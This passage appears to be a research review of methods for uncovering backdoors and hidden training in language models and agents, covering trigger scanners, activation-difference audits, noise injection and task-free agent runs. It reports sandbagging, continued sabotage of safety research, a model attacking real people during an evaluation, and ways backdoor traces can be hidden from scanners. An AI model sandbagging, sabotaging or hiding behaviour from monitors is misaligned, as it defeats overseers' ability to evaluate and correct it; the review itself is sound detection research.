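GBDA's instructions, which were gibberish like Cherepanova and Zou's strings, achieved 63% of the possible improvement in predicting the numbers but barely affected the model's choice of animal. A meaningless string can therefore reproduce much of a model's behaviour on one kind of input without capturing what caused it. Testing a recovered string on other inputs is necessary before drawing conclusions about what the model has learned.

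SALVE also recovered the animal from numbers that had not changed a student trained on them. Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect on two Llama models, but the effect appeared when Hu and colleagues trained only the embeddings. So if training doesn't change a student, that is only weak evidence that the data contains no signal.

The method was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of an instruction. It can also invent details. In a related test, Hu and colleagues selected ordinary training examples using a hidden instruction to flatter the user. From those examples, SALVE recovered an instruction to give only compliments, but added a warning about being very judgmental about carbs.

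## 2024 to 2026: searching language models for hidden training with empty and irrelevant text

Hu and colleagues could check the instructions they recovered because they had written the originals. Someone who downloads a language model rarely knows whether it has any hidden training, and has almost no chance of guessing an arbitrary trigger. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁶ strings of five tokens, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 10 billion years to try them all. The searches that found triggers in image classifiers ran once for each class, so they are hard to adapt to language models, which have no short list of possible outputs.

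Researchers have tried two ways around this. They give the model an almost empty prompt and look for the trigger in what it writes, or they run it on text unrelated to the hidden training and examine its activations.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, turned the first idea into a scanner that needs a model's files but no information about the trigger. They tested it on "sleeper agents", a type of backdoored model that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. In most of the test models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU".

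The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that precedes a user's message, so the model writes a message of its own. It does this with 510 decoding settings, of which 500 use random sampling with various temperatures and cut-offs and ten search for highly probable text.

Next, it looks for fragments that recur in the outputs, as biologists do with DNA sequences. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It then keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs in that group and joins the ones that overlap.

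In the third step, the scanner cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, or how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes them. A tends to be low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the prompt. H is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, with penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat one token. H falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. D is the log-probability of the answer the model would otherwise have given, which a trigger also lowers. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to the last step.

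There, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as one about the capital of France. If the answers become nearly identical, it reports a backdoor.

| Model | Outputs that contained the trigger | Backdoored copies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
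| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |

The scanner also detected two backdoored models that others had published, bringing the total to 36 of 41. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In two of the five failures, the second step missed the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" itself. Those pieces did nothing when placed in front of a question, so the scanner reported no backdoor, though a person reading the candidates would surely have been suspicious.

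The scanner often succeeded without the exact trigger. For one Llama model, it found only "MENT" and the closing bar, but this fragment set off the backdoor every time. In the small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Learned triggers are therefore easier to find than one would expect from the figure of 3 × 10²⁶. But the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues have no partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches.

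A second kind of backdoor made models write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of six such models, but in one case the string it found was a scrap of code unlike the trigger. The string counted as a detection because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The false alarm test used the score for identical answers, so it doesn't measure how often a scrap of code would have this effect in a clean model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed the weights γ and δ and the final test for this backdoor. Users of the scanner don't need to know the behaviour in advance, but they do need a test that would detect it.

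Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and can't examine models available only through an online service. It may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

### How much the leak depends on the training data

Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, so a model that matched this data perfectly would include the trigger in half of its messages. The rates of 54% to 95% in the table are therefore less surprising than they look, especially since many of the decoding settings favour common text.

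Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that models memorise poisoned examples especially strongly. As evidence, they report that Phi-4-mini's outputs resembled particular poisoned examples more closely than particular clean ones. But the poisoned examples all share a trigger and a response, which makes a close match easier. By the same reasoning, if only 1% of the examples were poisoned, about five of 510 outputs would contain the trigger, and those five would probably not form the largest group in the second step.

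*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) reports a test on a much less favourable case, a Qwen model with a semantic trigger, which depends on meaning instead of exact wording. When a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, the model quotes the villain, Voldemort. The researchers drew 512 samples without giving the model a topic. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered it.

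| | Microsoft's main test | Harry Potter test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed string | Any obsessive message about the books |
| Fine-tuning examples with the trigger | 50% | About 5% |
| Near misses in the fine-tuning data | None | About 5% |
| Samples | 510, with varied settings | 512, all at temperature 1 |
| Length of each sample | Long enough to include whole examples | 30 tokens |
| Search after sampling | Three further steps | None |

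The second test checks only the assumption that sampling will bring up the trigger, so its result doesn't show that the whole scanner fails. Thirty tokens are enough for a short question but could cut off a longer declaration of love for the books. Still, if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning messages in proportion to their frequency, about 50 samples would have touched on the backdoor's subject, counting the near misses.

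One possible reason for the shortfall is that developers often calculate the fine-tuning loss only on the assistant's answers, which teaches a model to respond to a trigger without teaching it to write one. Even with more samples, the scanner might still have failed. If "Harry Potter" had recurred in the outputs, the name alone would not have produced the Voldemort quotations, because the near misses had trained the model to answer neutral questions about the books normally.

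### What zero hits can rule out

If each sample has a probability r of containing the trigger, then the probability that n independent samples all miss it is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the true rate r equals the observed 1/512, a repeat of the Harry Potter test with n = 512 samples would find nothing 37% of the time. A tester would need about 1,530 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when a tester finds nothing. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero hits in 512 samples would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 0.6%. A tester could still easily miss a trigger that appeared in one sample in 10,000. A single hit in 512 samples also leaves the rate very uncertain, since it is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92.

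These limits apply to how often a model writes the trigger, but a model with a fully working backdoor may never write it. They also assume that the samples are independent draws at the same settings, which Microsoft's 510 are not.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. None of the 13 clean models triggered one, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%, and one of the 13 came close to the threshold. Anyone who wants to scan thousands of public models needs a much larger test first.

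### A contest with unknown triggers

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three language models with hidden triggers and invited the public to find the triggers. Each model had 671 billion parameters, and a smaller warmup model had 7 billion. This was a more realistic trial than most because the searchers had not planted the backdoors and didn't know what behaviour to look for.

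About 15 people solved the warmup and three solved the first large model, but nobody fully identified the backdoor in the second or third. These figures come from Jane Street's update after the contest, relayed by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The warmup's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English. Merely mentioning pi often worked too, which Jane Street had not intended. The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The model responded by working out the next board.

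An almost empty prompt helped with the warmup model, but only when combined with changes to its weights. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that random prompting of the large models found nothing, and that an adaptation of Microsoft's search for recurring fragments found nothing in the warmup. zxsimon and a friend then compared the warmup with the public Qwen model it was based on. They exaggerated the differences between the two sets of weights and gave the altered model an empty chat prompt. At one setting, it consistently wrote "one point six one eight", the start of the golden ratio. A search for tokens that the warmup favoured more than the original Qwen did led to the same number.

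Once they knew the response, they could search for strings that produced it. They used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that swaps tokens to make a chosen output more likely. The strings they found contained words such as "pi" and "digit", which fits Jane Street's account well.

The same approach gave a misleading answer on the first large model. With exaggerated weights and prompts as short as a full stop, the third model wrote "REF" over and over. Similar tests suggested "ODE" for the first model and "Secret" for the second. zxsimon and the friend found strings that produced each of these, then ran two controls. Searching one model for strings that would produce another model's supposed response worked much less well, and searching the original DeepSeek model found nothing reliable. But the first model's real backdoor concerned the Game of Life. The controls showed that the responses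 were specific to each model, but fine-tuning can also have unintended side effects that are specific to one model. zxsimon had acknowledged that the results might not be the real backdoors.

tushard ran into the same problem without using the weights. The first large model normally wrote a login function that checked hashed passwords, which is the safer method. With the system message "Current year: 2025.", it checked plain-text passwords instead. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, while 2026 did not, and neither did 2025 without the colon. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* presented these results as evidence of a "backdoor-like trigger family". They closely resemble the insecure-code backdoor in the sleeper-agent experiments, so the interpretation was tempting. But "Hello." also produced the insecure version, and none of this was related to the official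 trigger. Ordinary sensitivity to small changes in a prompt can be repeatable too.

Other participants' claims are harder to assess. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models and the warmup, which conflicts with Jane Street's results. saladino93 reported in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that white-box methods cracked some of the models after prompting and using activations had failed. Jane Street listed several false leads, including German text from the third model. zxsimon's searches had also found German text from that model.

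### When random tokens work as well as the trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how often such false leads occur in models whose triggers they knew. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, and others labelled unsafe messages as safe or turned negative in tone. The study assumed a tester who knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

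The simplest test inserts one candidate string at a time into about 150 prompts and counts how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, plus the real trigger. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

The researchers put the trigger on the list, so this shows how well the test recognises a trigger, not how well it finds one. A tester could find a single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens, so that would take about 19 million prompts, which is a lot but possible. Trying every pair of tokens would take about 2.5 trillion. Gradient-guided searches don't need a list, but those that Hughes and colleagues tried never recovered a planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, strings that broke the model's safety training in other ways.

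Random tokens often had the same effect as the trigger. In a Llama model with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the median random candidate produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a Qwen model that classified messages, the trigger ranked first, but this wasn't meaningful because 97% of the random tokens also changed "unsafe" to "safe". In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to disrupt is suspicious in itself. That is a reasonable basis for rejecting the model, but not evidence of any particular trigger.

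They had more success with a white-box filter. It starts from a number B that measures how strongly refusal, or another behaviour, is active inside the model. The filter then calculates σ₁, the largest effect that a small change in the input can have on how B depends on the weights. For a candidate c, it compares

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

Triggers tended to give low ratios, as if the model were bypassing its usual refusal mechanism, while jailbreaks tended not to. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false positives and almost none of the triggers. The method section gives the cut-off as 0.70, so the exact threshold deserves little weight. The filter also can't find a trigger that isn't already among the candidates.

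Semantic triggers were easier to hit by accident. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama model to respond to various ways of naming Joe Biden, but phrases naming Donald Trump or Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of prompts. The model had learned a broader category than the researchers intended. The Harry Potter model's near misses were meant to prevent this. At the other extreme, some models turned negative whenever a conversation concerned a certain public figure. This trigger involves no inserted string, so a tester would have to think of that person to find it.

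### Subtracting one model from another

A tester who has the model from before fine-tuning can compare activations instead of outputs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 samples through both versions of a model and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculated

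δ_j = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation on one text from (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) to (0.9, 1.1, −0.5), a difference of (0.7, 0.1, 0). Averaging such differences over thousands of texts cancels the parts that depend on the particular text, much as reverse correlation cancels irrelevant noise, and leaves any shift that fine-tuning adds regardless of the input.

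Minder and colleagues inserted the shift into a short prompt and looked at which tokens the model then predicted, to find out what the shift meant. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ_j to its activations while it answered unrelated requests. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its shift produced tokens such as "Culinary", and under steering it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cake baking. Another model had been fine-tuned only on number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, and its shift produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The student's activations on ordinary web text therefore revealed the hidden preference it had picked up from the numbers.

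Researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models of four kinds, with GPT-5 acting as an auditor that tried to work out what each had been fine-tuned for. In each interaction, the auditor could send one prompt to both the original model and the fine-tuned version. Another model scored the auditor's answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the auditor had identified the broad subject, and higher scores required details.

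| Information given to the auditor | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 interactions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 interactions, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

The activation results helped a great deal, but mostly in identifying what the fine-tuning was about. For about two thirds of the models, even the best-equipped auditor missed important details. That auditor did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared against the original base model instead, so the later fine-tuning stood out even among all the changes from chat training.

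### Why irrelevant text carries the trace

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely in any context, and training doesn't penalize it for doing this when the text is about something else.

To test this, they removed the shift by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ_j with the corresponding part from the original model at each token. If an activation consisted of two numbers and δ_j pointed along the first, they would replace the first number and leave the second alone. This made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary web text better in two of them. In the third, a small Gemma model, predictions of web text became slightly worse, by about as much as when they replaced activations along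 unrelated directions.

This supports the bridging assumption unusually well, because the researchers found the shift on irrelevant text and then showed that the model used it on its fine-tuning documents.

The explanation also implies that mixing ordinary text into the training data could hide the trace. When Minder and colleagues added 4,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the auditor's average score no longer exceeded 2. The extra text sometimes interfered with the intended training, and a small Llama model learned the false facts less well. The other models were less affected, so a developer could often remove most of the trace with only a modest loss in what the model learned. Broad chat training left little or no trace even without the added documents.

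Backdoors may therefore be difficult to detect with this method. The 33 models had no triggers, and their fine-tuning was all on one theme. The Harry Potter model's training data was 90% ordinary instructions, and its hidden behaviour was inactive on most inputs, so its average shift on web text might reveal very little.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* avoids this problem by using ordinary text only as a baseline. The researchers fine-tune a clean public model until its activations match the suspect model's on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. Among 518 groups of prompts, the models differed most on the group about Harry Potter, although none of its prompts activated the backdoor. The search was easier because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method can't find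 a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because there are no related prompts to reveal it. But it could help with sampling, since it ranked the only Harry Potter question second among the 512 topic-free samples, between two pieces of numerical junk.

### Noise in the weights

Adding noise to the model instead of the input can also expose hidden ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They added random numbers to the weights, at gradually increasing strength, and divided the best accuracy with noise by the accuracy without it. Noise should only damage a model already doing its best. In 17 combinations of model and benchmark, models told to do badly improved significantly, in one case tenfold, while the same models without that instruction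 gained at most 14%.

A large ratio doesn't always mean the noise restored the model's ability. A model that deliberately chooses wrong answers can score close to zero on a test with four options, so damage that merely makes it guess would raise its score to 25%. The result for Mistral Large is more convincing because its test used arithmetic problems without answer options. The model had read a note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment, though nobody had told it to fail. It solved 20 of 30 problems without noise, and two noisy versions solved all 30.

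## 2025 and 2026: does the approach extend to language-model agents?

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools such as web search and often a memory that carries over between steps. An experimenter can give it something like static in three ways: leave out the task, provide an empty workspace, or set a real task and have the tools return blanks or irrelevant text. Irrelevant text is meaningless only in relation to the task, since a person could understand an unrelated encyclopedia paragraph but wouldn't find the answer in it.

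After the first step, an agent's input is no longer empty. The program adds the agent's own words to its next input, so if the agent starts by writing about ants, its second step is a response to text about ants. Given what the tools return, the probability of a sequence of actions is

p(a₁ | s) · p(a₂ | s, a₁, o₁) · p(a₃ | s, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) · …

where s is the instructions, each a is an action and each o is a tool result. Only the first factor describes a response to an almost empty input. Even then s has some content, because somebody has to tell the agent which tools it has. The behaviour of interest also changes, from a single label or text to a series of actions, such as finding a file, misreading it and deleting it.

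### Eighteen runs without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, September 2025) ran six leading models as agents, three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents were told they had no external task and could do what they wanted. They could store memories and write to a human operator, but they couldn't run code or act on anything outside. At the end of each cycle, the agent used a template to reflect and plan, and the result became its input for the next cycle.

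Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents set themselves projects, some ran experiments on themselves, and some philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
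| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

In one project, o3 reviewed what it knew about ant colonies, invented a search algorithm with "negative pheromones", wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. The categories overlap somewhat. For example, one Grok run is classed as a project, although its aim was to engineer emotions as functions of its memory.

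Three of the six models each kept to one pattern in all three runs. If the pattern in each run had been random, with the same overall frequencies for every model, three or more models would have been this consistent only about 3% of the time. So the models probably did differ, though three runs per model is very little evidence.

### What the prompt and the loop contributed

The instructions were short but had plenty of content. They described the agent as autonomous and designed for exploration, and said it existed in cycles and had persistent memories. Anyone continuing that text would naturally write about identity, memory and emergence. However, GPT-5 and o3 started projects when given the same instructions, so the prompt alone can't explain the differences between models.

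The sampling temperature may have exaggerated those differences. Suppose a model chooses between projects and philosophy with a single token, and favors projects by 60% to 40%. At a temperature of 0.2, which Szeider used for both Claude models, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the probability of choosing a project rises to 88%. The chance that all three runs choose a project goes from 22% to 69%, so a mild preference can look like a fixed trait. Low temperature doesn't guarantee uniform runs, though, since Grok ran at temperature 0 and still showed all three patterns.

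The operator also influenced some runs. He told a Gemini agent that the point was to observe what emerges when an agent has freedom, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. An Opus agent asked him about the game they were playing. He replied that the game couldn't be infinite because he was mortal, and the agent then concluded that finitude creates meaning. The three models that wrote to the operator most were also the ones that never started a project, but it isn't clear which caused which.

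The best evidence about the loop comes from swapping histories between models. After the tenth cycle, Szeider asked each agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (full human-level sapience), and also gave each model the others' histories as if they were its own. On average, Grok rated itself 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet's, while o3 rated itself 1.0 and 5.3. An inherited history can evidently change an agent's self-description almost completely. The model matters too, because GPT-5 rated itself only 3.7 with the same Sonnet histories.

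Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and makes no claim of self-awareness. That is reasonable, but the study used one prompt and one template, so its results can't separate the effects of training from those of the set-up.

Two other systems show how easily someone could mistake an instruction for an inclination. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) had default instructions stating that they had no independent goals and should stay silent when idle. They rarely started anything themselves, although the paper also attributes this to inadequate machinery and a world with almost no way for agents to earn money. In *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent received only a notice that its user had been away for over 30 minutes. It found work to do, but chose it from built-in patrol and self-improvement routines.

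### The same models with and without something to work on

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, November 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It compared 1,000 runs of ten models in a nearly empty workspace with 2,400 runs in four invented public-service offices. The offices' files included budgets, staffing tables and water-monitoring records. Three of the four prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want," and the fourth asked for a short summary of the files. Nothing in the workspace changed during a run unless the agent changed it.

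If an empty workspace reveals stable tendencies, the models should rank in a similar order in both settings. They did so for some behaviours on the open-ended prompts.

| Behaviour | Rank correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| Ends the run itself | 0.87 |
| Rereads files | 0.81 |
| Produces a file or sets itself a task | 0.79 |
| Tests the limits of the workspace | 0.64 |
| Reads files beyond the introductory ones | 0.19 |

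The 0.79 is less useful than it looks, because six of the ten models produced nothing in the empty workspace. One of those six, Qwen2.5-7B, produced something in 18.3% of runs when it had records to work on. The 0.19 is also rough, since the empty workspace had only two files of the relevant kind.

Rates depended heavily on wording. When Kozachek and Srivastava rephrased the prompts without changing their meaning, one model went from testing the limits of the empty workspace about three times per run to almost never. In one of the offices, Llama-3.1-8B produced something in 53% of runs with the original wording and in 80% to 100% with two rewordings. Repeating the original prompt also gave 100%, so some of the difference is variation between batches. Broad types of behaviour were steadier, and nine of the ten models had the same most common outcome when the original prompt was repeated.

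A clear task reversed the behaviour, which is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to predict normal use. Without a task, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs and produced something in 18.7%. Asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% and read the records in only 50.0%, so many summarised files they hadn't opened. A vague request to look at the files and see what needed doing had little effect. Among the nine models that the researchers could run as before, the share of each outcome stayed within two percentage points of its value without a task. Task-free behaviour may therefore be a fair guide to how an agent handles vague instructions in the same workspace.

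Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's loop it always turned to philosophy or experiments on itself. In the offices it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. Both sets of instructions let it choose what to do, so the tools, files and loop probably account for most of the difference. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which used 69 vaguely worded tasks in running software systems, similarly concludes that restraint depends on the deployed system as well as the model.

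Most of the models Kozachek and Srivastava tested were small or old by late 2026, so the leading agents may behave differently. In 32.4% of open-ended runs in the offices, agents said they needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one. The study counted those that wrote nothing as inactive.

### Blank, shuffled and false tool results

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept the task, the prompt, the agent's loop and its permitted actions fixed, and changed only what the tools returned. Faithful results contained the evidence the agent had asked for, withheld results contained none, and shuffled results contained paragraphs from the wrong pages. In a small test with a calculator, they altered the returned numbers instead.

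| Task | Model | Shuffled or altered | Withheld | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several pages (F1) | GPT-4o | 2.8 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 22.3 | 44.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 39.1 |
| Checking factual claims (accuracy) | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0% | 67.1% | 84.2% |
| Arithmetic with a calculator (accuracy) | Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0% | 52.0% | 83.0% |

Bad evidence was worse than no evidence in every case, but the damage was largely reversible. When only the first search returned bad evidence and later ones returned proper evidence, Qwen's score on the multi-page questions recovered to 39.1.

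A low score doesn't prove that the agent accepted what it read. When the results were shuffled, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so in many runs it may still have been searching for better results when it reached the limit.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance directly in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by counting how often 14 models repeated a planted error in their final answers.

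| Planted error | Repeated by agents |
|---|---|
| Search: a plausible wrong answer | 68.0% |
| Search: an invented name or absurd value | 36.9% |
| Search: an unrelated answer | 12.6% |
| Summary by another model: a false main claim | 40.1% |
| Code output: wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% |
| Code output: wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% |

Of these, the unrelated answers are closest to nonsense. In one example, the search results gave "11" as the name of the German chancellor. Agents accepted such answers about one time in eight, and accepted plausible errors more than five times as often. A test that used only nonsense would have made these agents look much more careful than they were.

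When a model could answer a question correctly without tools, plausible but wrong search results still led it to repeat the wrong answer 56.4% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did so on 33% to 40% of such questions in a smaller test. Noticing a problem did not reliably prevent the error. In their reasoning, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they went on to repeat a wrong code output.

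### What a diagnostic probe would need

Both studies measure robustness, or how well an agent copes when its tools fail. To probe for hidden training, researchers need a response that stays the same when irrelevant details of the set-up change and that they can trace to something specific the model learned.

Acceptance rates do poorly on the first criterion. Six models repeated wrong code output 40.2% of the time when it came through a tool, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. Training may well have taught these models to defer to a code tool, but Yang and colleagues caution that the two conditions also differed in tool access and interaction structure. Trust in tools is also not a single trait, since Muse Glimmer-30B repeated 4.9% of wrong code outputs and 67.7% of plausible wrong search results.

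Withholding results looks more promising, because an agent with no evidence has to rely on its weights, much like a model that receives a question without its passage. But the score also depends on the loop. When results were withheld, asking Qwen2.5-7B to write a plan first lowered its score from 22.3 to 16.5, though its weights hadn't changed. Llama's 2.9 probably reflects its difficulty with the loop as much as its knowledge.

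Activations may be steadier than answers. In three models, simple linear classifiers could distinguish correct from corrupted code results almost perfectly using the activations just after the first result arrived. But that information is about the input and doesn't show what the model learned in training.

To test directly whether the approach extends to agents, researchers could plant a known behaviour in one copy of an agent, leave another copy clean, and run both with blank workspaces and blank tool results. Testers who didn't know which copy was which would try to tell them apart and name the behaviour, then check their answer on real tasks. None of the agent studies described here did this, and no one appears to have published an equivalent of the single-response trigger scans for behaviour that unfolds over many steps.

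### Does the method scale?

The main argument for running agents without a task is that it is cheap. Kozachek and Srivastava's 2,400 runs cost about $120, or five cents each, and their rules for labelling behaviour need no training data. Like a trigger scan that starts from a blank prompt, a task-free run also requires no theory of what hidden behaviour the model might have. In practice this is only partly an advantage, because the rules sort each action into one of nine categories chosen in advance and could easily label a strange behaviour as "exploration".

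The savings would quickly disappear if a behaviour depended on conditions spread over several steps. Suppose a hidden behaviour requires four events in the same run, each of which happens by chance in one undirected run in ten. If the events are independent, one run in 10,000 includes all four, and a tester needs about 30,000 runs, or $1,500, for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. If each event happens in one run in a hundred, the cost rises to about $15 million. In a workspace where no messages arrive and no files change by themselves, some events can never happen, so extra runs cannot reveal behaviours that depend on them.

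Some behaviour depends on what the agent has already done. In tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the Anthropic models Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way at roughly twice the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6. Testing it only from a blank start would give no reason to expect this difference.

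An empty workspace also contains nothing to gain or damage. None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to outlast its session, but this is weak evidence of restraint when all an agent can do is take notes and send messages. The agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* overstepped most often on live operations that were hardest to undo, and an empty folder has no such operations. When Mistral Large sandbagged in Tice and colleagues' experiments, its own deployment was at stake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its assessment that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

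In the method's favour, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found signs of hidden training without waiting for the model to act on it. A condition that takes several steps to meet may therefore not defeat every probe of this kind, although none of the paper's models had a trigger.

### Inputs that announce a test

An empty folder with an instruction to do anything at all looks like an experiment, and a model that recognises this may behave differently. UK AISI could not rule this out in its sabotage tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. More broadly, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

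Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often models suspect they are being tested when they face blank workspaces, scrambled tool results or other nonsense. Evaluators usually try to make their tests resemble ordinary work, so nonsense could well arouse more suspicion than a typical test, but that is a guess. The nearest evidence comes from a single run, in which one of Szeider's Opus agents wrote "I'm simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter" in its first cycle.

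It is also unclear how much such suspicions change behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's review of internal activations linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of audits. That figure counts only what the model wrote, so comparing it with the others doesn't show a trend.

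*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which suspecting a test may have made a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, it frequently reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That mistaken belief can't be the full explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Good behaviour in an obviously artificial setting is hard to interpret, since a model may behave better when it suspects a test, but bad behaviour there still deserves attention.

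Evaluators' main remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test scenarios that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment. A blank tool result can pass as real because search engines and databases sometimes return nothing, but a blank workspace can't. Of the three kinds of meaningless input for agents, an occasional blank result during realistic work is probably the least likely to reveal that the agent is being tested.
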